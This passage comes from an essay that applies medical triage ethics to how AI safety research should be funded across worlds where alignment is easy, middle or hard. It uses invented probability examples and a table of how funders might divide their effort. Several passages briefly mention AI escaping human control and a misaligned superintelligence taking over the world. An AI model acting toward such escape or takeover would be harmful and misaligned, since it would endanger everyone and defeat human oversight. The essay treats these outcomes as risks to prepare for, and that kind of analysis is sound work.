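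In Carlsmith's terms, though, evaluators mainly improve risk evaluation. They may give a company reasons to stop, but they don't add years. Only the coordination Amodei proposed could do that on a large scale, and no company can achieve it alone.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of one of its models over safety and security concerns. This shows that a company can hold back a product it has doubts about, which might be enough in an easy world but would gain little time in a hard one, because rivals would carry on. President Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle, since a global slowdown would need the American government's support. At the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

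If a slowdown did happen, someone would have to triage the possible futures again. A funder who expects superintelligence in three years may reasonably reject a research programme that needs ten. If governments then agree to a ten-year delay, the reason for that rejection disappears, but the rejection will stand unless the funder reconsiders it. The people at Memorial who could have carried Everett to a helicopter didn't know he was upstairs. Similarly, the diplomats who negotiate a delay may never meet the people who rejected the research it would make possible. Funders could record what each rejection depends on, such as a deadline or a missing tool, and review the decision when that changes.

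Re-triage can also make a label worse. If superintelligence looks likely to arrive sooner, projects that need many years may have to give way to ones that can finish in time.

### Approaches that nobody tries

Research can fall into the same loop as the patients with the worrying brain scan. Suppose reviewers decide that a theoretical approach to alignment is hopeless, and nobody funds it. Ten years later another panel takes its lack of results as confirmation, even though no results were possible because nobody was working on it.

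A lack of results is evidence only to the extent that results would have appeared if the approach were sound. Suppose an approach has a 10% chance of being workable. A two-year trial would show an encouraging sign 30% of the time if it is workable, and never if it isn't. After a blank trial, the probability that it is workable becomes

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.072

or about 7%. If a five-year trial would show a sign 80% of the time, a blank result lowers the probability to about 2%. If nobody tries the approach, the probability stays at 10% however many years go by.

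A time-limited trial would break the loop. A funder could pay a small team for a fixed period, write down beforehand what would count as progress, and stop if none appears. As with brain injuries, the period has to suit the subject. Two years may be plenty for a new way of training models but far too short for a new mathematical theory, so a funder who gives every team two years will repeatedly conclude, wrongly, that theoretical work fails.

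Who reviews a case also matters. In Elmer and colleagues' study, at least one expert saw a 5% chance of recovery in 443 cases, but all the experts did in only 70. A funder who requires unanimous support would likewise turn down many approaches that one well-informed reviewer considers worth trying. It might also help to include reviewers from outside the group that first rejected an approach, since specialists from the treating hospital were more pessimistic than the other experts.

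Not every neglected idea deserves a trial. In more than a third of the cardiac-arrest cases, all the experts put the chance of recovery below 1%, and many neglected research ideas are probably neglected for equally good reasons. Wrongly giving up is also easier to reverse in research, because someone can return to an abandoned approach if there is time, whereas patients are rarely reassessed after doctors withdraw life support.

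### Making a failure less bad

The counterpart to comfort care is work that would improve the outcome if AI escapes human control. This includes building refuges where some people might survive and trying to ensure that a system with the wrong goals at least doesn't have cruel ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preventing the outcomes that would involve the most suffering.

The worked examples gave such efforts no value, because they counted only the probability of a good outcome. To include them, suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and extinction 0. In hard worlds, a network of refuges creates a 20% chance of a lesser catastrophe worth 10, in which some people survive. With hard worlds at a probability of 0.3, the refuges add

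0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6

Research aimed at middle worlds raised the probability of a good outcome by 0.06, which adds 6 on the same scale. Comfort care adds much less unless some failures are much worse than extinction. If hard worlds would otherwise end in suffering that someone rates at −100, comfort care that gives them a 20% chance of ending at 0 instead also adds 6. The figure of 0.6 somewhat understates the value of the refuges, because they would also be useful in middle worlds where the research fails.

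The dispute over the injections at Memorial suggests a limit on work to soften an AI catastrophe. One of the coroner's advisers, the ethicist Arthur Caplan, wrote that under American standards of palliative care, a patient's death can't be the goal of treatment. Similarly, work to soften a catastrophe should not make it more likely. Building refuges might do so if leaders with access to one became more willing to take risks. If the chance of success in middle worlds fell by two percentage points, the loss would be 0.4 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.8, more than the 0.6 the refuges were worth in hard worlds.

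### "Our plan is to die"

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that alignment is extremely hard, and he complains that many approaches seem to imply "and if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die." He thinks improving people's prospects in worlds where alignment is that hard is still well worth the effort.

One objection to the three-way rule is that it could leave nothing prepared for the hard worlds. If middle worlds always offer the larger gain, a planner who ranks each new unit of effort by the same fixed figures will put all the effort there. An army surgeon who never returned to the expectant tent would be making the same mistake.

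Carlsmith argues that people should improve their competence wherever this brings the highest expected value, rather than trying to be safe whatever the problem turns out to be. A researcher who insists on mathematical proof that a system is safe may neglect less rigorous methods that would have helped. He also gives the more extreme example of a world where a sudden breakthrough lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. Someone determined to survive even that may end up supporting a highly coercive world government, which would do a great deal of damage in every milder case. Lee quotes a similar view from the World Medical Association, that it is unethical to keep a patient alive "at all costs" when there is no hope and others need the resources.

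The complaint and the reply can both be right, because returns diminish. Suppose a planner divides a budget between middle and hard worlds, and returns in each follow a logarithmic curve, as they do in the threshold model. If a and b are the products of probability and gain for hard and middle worlds when both receive equal effort, the best share for hard worlds is

a / (a + b)

With the original products of 0.003 and 0.060, hard worlds should get about 5% of the budget. With 20% doubt about both labels, the products become 0.0144 and 0.0488, and the share rises to about 23%.

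The money doesn't all have to go to attempts to align superintelligence. Carlsmith describes an outcome he calls "costly non-failure", in which people keep control of AI but give up some of the main benefits that superintelligence would bring. A surgeon who can't save a crushed leg may still save the patient by amputating it. Similarly, even if nobody can align a superintelligence, people may still be able to decide not to build it. But if nobody ever solves alignment, governments would have to maintain that restraint indefinitely, which is much harder than a ten-year delay.

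## Do fairness and individual claims carry over?

A triage officer who passes over a patient may have to justify the decision to the patient or the family, but a planner who gives hard worlds 5% of a research budget has no such person to answer to. How much this difference matters depends on what a patient can object to.

In *Ethical Resource Distribution after Biological, Chemical, or Radiological Terrorism*, Iserson and Pesik (2003) imagine a chemical attack on a city whose hospitals have enough supplies to treat about 150 moderately ill people or 50 seriously ill ones. Treating the moderately ill would reach three times as many people, but the seriously ill are in more danger and might reasonably ask why being sicker should count against them.

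### The case for saving the most lives

Moskop and Iserson think the best justification for triage may well be the principle of utility, under which the right action is the one that brings the greatest net benefit to everyone affected. Everyone's interests count, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh any one person's loss.

The principle has some awkward consequences. If future patients count, doctors may have to treat ambulance crews first, because a crew that recovers can save others. And if doctors may let one patient die to save several, someone could ask why they shouldn't kill a healthy person whose organs would save several others. The usual answer is that killing is worse than failing to rescue, but adding up the benefits doesn't by itself explain why.

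Some ethicists have instead tried to base triage on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and argued that they would make the worst-off as well off as possible. Gerald Winslow argued that people choosing triage rules this way would want to reduce their chance of dying, so they would give priority to patients whom doctors can save without using a disproportionate share of the supplies. Moskop and Iserson reply that the worst-off people in a disaster are arguably the ones most likely to die, so a rule designed for them would treat them first, and more people would die overall.

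Scholars also disagree about whether triage in practice has been egalitarian or utilitarian. Baker and Strosberg (1992), in *Triage and Equality*, distinguish the two and complain that people confuse them. In their account, egalitarian triage is widespread and successful on battlefields, in emergency rooms and in intensive care, while utilitarian triage has appeared only sporadically and typically collapses under public scrutiny. Larrey's rule of treating the dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank, is egalitarian in this sense. *Triage in a Pandemic* makes a similar distinction but classifies modern care in multiple-casualty incidents as utilitarian.

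If both accounts are right, the three-way rule that AI planners borrow is the kind of triage the public has found harder to accept. Moskop and Iserson cite a possible reason from the ethicist Robert Veatch, who argues that health professionals are likely to favour saving the most lives, while the public is likely to favour treating the sickest first. An unpopular rule can still be right, but specialists who assume that everyone shares their aim may be mistaken.

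### Taurek's coin

The philosopher John Taurek made the best-known attack on counting lives in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines having a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each of them a 50% chance, and he would do the same with fifty people in place of the five.

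Taurek asks what anyone could tell David if the drug were David's own. If someone told David that five deaths are worse than one, he might ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose a life, as David would, but nobody would lose five. Taurek would add up the value of objects when deciding which to rescue from a fire, but he thinks people are different because what matters is the loss to each of them.

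In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake. A stranger holding the drug would lose nothing by giving it to the five, so the stranger doesn't have David's excuse. Parfit also thinks losses can add up even if nobody feels the total. Fifty headaches involve more suffering than one, whether they all happen to one person or to fifty. Saving the five doesn't treat David as worth less: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Parfit grants that there is some case for flipping a coin, because David has done nothing to deserve his bad luck, but a coin can only move the bad luck to other people.

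Parfit's reply won't persuade someone who denies that losses to different people add up, so *Save the Five* (2025) tries to start from a premise that Taurek's supporters could accept. Six people will end up on two islands, five on the larger and one on the smaller. A die roll yesterday decided who goes to the smaller one, but nobody has seen the result. The rescue ship can reach only one island. Sending it to the larger island gives each person a five-in-six chance of survival, and sending it to the smaller gives each a one-in-six chance. The rescuer can therefore justify choosing the larger island to all six people in the same way, by saying that it gives them their best chance.

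Taurek had accepted something similar, so he and his critics disagree less on this point than his proposal to flip a coin suggests. He allowed that people who jointly pay for a rescue ship could agree in advance to save the larger number, provided none of them knows which group they will be in.

### Scores that count against people

Patients can accept the aim of saving the most lives and still object to how a hospital predicts who will live. For example, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients in data on 95,549 American intensive-care patients. Among those with a SOFA score below 6, who get the highest priority under one widely copied set of rules, 3.8% of white patients died, compared with 2.7% of Black patients. Part of the reason may be that the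 score uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to judge kidney function, and Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. The difference is small, but near a cut-off it could keep someone from getting a bed.

Disabled people have made a similar complaint about the Clinical Frailty Scale, which rates people as frailer if they need help with daily activities. *Frailty Triage* points out that someone with a stable muscle or joint condition may need such help without having the kind of frailty that makes intensive care less likely to work. After disability groups objected, NICE, which writes England's national treatment guidance, amended its advice on using the scale.

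A more accurate score would answer both complaints, but it would not help patients who really do need more care than others. *No protocol and no liability* describes a survey of American hospitals' ventilator rules in which 38.5% gave lower priority to patients who would use more resources, and only 26.9% specified that disability should not affect the decision. Under the first kind of rule, a disabled patient could lose a ventilator even if everyone predicted her needs correctly. She could object that the rule turns an existing disadvantage into a reason to let her die. Someone who cares only about the total number of lives saved has no good answer except that others would otherwise die instead.

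### Nobody lives in an unrealised world

A funder who feels that hard worlds deserve a fair chance might flip a coin to choose between them and middle worlds. With the original figures, a unit of effort is worth 0.060 in middle worlds and 0.003 in hard ones, so flipping a coin yields 0.0315 on average. This roughly halves the improvement in everyone's prospects and gives nobody anything in return, whereas Taurek's coin gives David a chance he would not otherwise have had.

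The same people would live or die whether the actual world is a middle one or a hard one. If it is a middle one, no hard world exists, and nobody in a hard world has died for lack of research. If it is hard, the people in danger are the ones the funder was trying to save with the approach that seemed most likely to work.

*Save the Five* has a simpler case that fits this better than the islands do. Only one person, Alex, is in danger, and somebody has rolled a die whose result nobody knows. One button saves Alex if the die came up 1, and another saves him if it came up anything else. The rescuer should obviously press the second button, not flip a coin between the two out of fairness to the possibility of a 1. The paper isn't about AI, but the difficulty of alignment, like the result of the die roll, may already be fixed even though nobody knows it. Choosing the plan most likely to succeed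 doesn't require anyone to weigh one person's life against another's, so even Taurek could accept it.

Rawls's concern for the worst-off also does not carry over from people to worlds. If planners gave priority to the worst-off worlds, as he did to the worst-off people, they would put everything into hard worlds and raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.3 percentage points instead of six. Everyone, including the worst-off people, would then be more likely to die.

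### People who do have a claim

A plan will often improve some people's prospects and worsen others', but the argument so far assumes that it changes everyone's in the same direction. Suppose AI would go well with a probability of 0.80 on its present course and 0.90 after a ten-year slowdown. The slowdown raises a healthy thirty-year-old's chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points. But suppose a woman will die within five years unless advanced AI produces a cure, and that it would do so in time if AI goes well without the slowdown. The slowdown cuts her chance of survival from 80% to almost nothing.

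She is in David's position and can ask his question. If we simply add up the chances, ten-point gains for eight healthy people balance her loss, and there are billions of healthy people. Parfit's reply to Taurek supports adding up their claims, but she still has a claim of her own. Taurek noticed that people who know they live at the less crowded end of an island might refuse to pay an equal share for a ship that will always go to the other end first. They might ask for a discount or some other benefit. By the same reasoning, a government that slows AI down could owe seriously ill people something, perhaps more money for ordinary medical research in the meantime.

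People also disagree about which harms matter. If planners count only survival, they may call a world "easy" despite mass unemployment and concentrated power. Someone who expects to lose her job could fairly object to that label. Her objection is the closest counterpart to the complaint about survival scores, because the measure behind the label can leave out harms that fall mainly on people who are already badly off, even though the label doesn't discriminate against the world itself.

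How much these people can demand depends on who is deciding. Taurek thinks a private citizen with a boat may rescue his friends first, but a Coast Guard captain may not, because the ship belongs equally to everyone in danger. A donor funding a favourite theory of alignment is more like the private citizen, and a government safety institute is more like the captain. AI companies fit neither description. If their own systems create the danger, they are more than rescuers, and Taurek's freedom to choose whom to help doesn't extend to putting strangers at risk.

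Some of the discomfort of triage therefore disappears. Doctors normally promise to put their own patient first, and Moskop and Iserson note that a triage officer can't make that promise to anyone. A researcher who stops working on hard worlds breaks no promise to the people in them and abandons no actual patient. But the researcher is still risking other people's lives, mostly without having asked them, and a careless estimate wrongs them even if the outcome is good.

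### Who does the sorting?

In a disaster, a single triage officer applies the same rules to everyone. Moskop and Iserson stress that officers are not free to sort patients as they like, which protects patients from the officers' prejudices. Iserson and Pesik want the most experienced clinicians to serve as triage officers, because triage officers act as society's "surrogate decisionmakers". They also want these clinicians to rehearse the hard choices well in advance. In the imaginary chemical attack, the hospitals' ethics committees have never discussed the question and are trying to arrange conference calls on jammed phone lines.

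Even in medicine, people may disagree about who has authority to write the rules. In November 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the national law on triage. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports that the court found that the law violated health workers' freedom to practise their occupation. According to a position paper by Germany's federal and state disability commissioners (2025), the court did not rule on the law's content because it held that the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The commissioners asked the states to agree quickly on uniform protection for disabled people.

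AI safety has no triage officer. Companies, governments, charities and individual researchers each sort the possible worlds for themselves, and nobody can order a private funder to use someone else's classification. Sorting patients by different classifications would be unfair, since two people with the same injuries could live or die depending on which officer they met. Worlds can't be treated unfairly, so fairness gives funders no reason to agree on a classification, though they may still need to coordinate to avoid wasting effort.

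### If everyone chooses the middle

Suppose ten funders each pay for one unit of effort. Returns diminish, so the second unit aimed at a group of worlds adds half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first unit is worth 0.006 in easy worlds, 0.0488 in middle worlds and 0.0144 in hard ones. These are the invented figures from earlier, and they allow for some doubt about the middle and hard labels.

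| How the ten funders divide | Easy | Middle | Hard | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choose the middle worlds | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.143 |
| In proportion to probability | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.139 |
| Each unit goes where it adds most | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.154 |

When all ten funders choose the middle worlds, the tenth adds only about 0.005 there. It would have added 0.0144 in hard worlds, almost three times as much. Each funder can truthfully claim to have picked the group where the first unit of effort does the most good, but that is the wrong basis for choosing when nine other units are already in place.

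Some people in the field suggest dividing researchers across levels of difficulty in proportion to how likely each level is. If hard worlds have a probability of 30%, about 30% of the work should suit them. This keeps every level covered. It would be foolish to lose because no one tried a workable approach that half the field thought was hopeless and the other half thought was unnecessary.

In the table, though, spreading funders by probability does slightly worse than crowding them into the middle, because it sends three to easy worlds, where together they add only 0.011. Probability measures how likely an effort is to be relevant, but not how much it would achieve if it were. As before, the best division follows probability multiplied by gain.

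Dividing research among possible worlds in proportion to their probability resembles a lottery that *Save the Five* mentions as an alternative to Taurek's coin. The lottery picks one of the six people at random, with equal chances, and the ship goes to that person's island. The group of five therefore has a five-in-six chance of rescue, and David has a one-in-six chance. Dividing the research this way looks equally fair, but while David receives a chance of rescue, there is nobody in those worlds to receive a share of the research.

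Spreading by probability works better when nobody knows where effort would achieve more. If the first unit of effort would bring the same gain in every group, the two rules give the same answer. That can't be true of easy worlds, where extra effort by definition does little. It might be roughly true of neighbouring levels within the middle group, such as scalable oversight and oversight that also inspects a system's internal workings. A funder with no strong view about which of those would gain more from extra work could sensibly divide money between them by probability. Individual researchers also have to consider their own abilities, since a good experimentalist may achieve nothing in pure theory.

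The funders in the table don't need an officer to reach the best division. If they chose one at a time and could see what the others had done, the first three would pick middle worlds and the fourth would pick hard ones. By the tenth, the split would be eight to two. This works only if funders publish what they support and have similar estimates of the gains. In practice their estimates differ, and a world that one funder considers middle can seem hopeless to another, which probably makes crowding less severe than in the table. Ten independent funders are also less likely to all misjudge the difficulty of alignment, whereas an officer who misjudged it would misdirect the whole field.

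Independence is much more dangerous when a single decision affects everyone. Suppose ten companies could each build a superintelligence, the actual world is hard, and each company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to go ahead. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

or about 65%. Nine cautious companies can't make up for the tenth. For decisions like this, there is a strong case for a protocol that everyone agrees on beforehand, as in a disaster. Moskop and Iserson want members of the public to help plan triage, along with doctors and ethicists. The argument for including them is at least as strong here, because a company that misjudges the danger puts everyone's life at risk.
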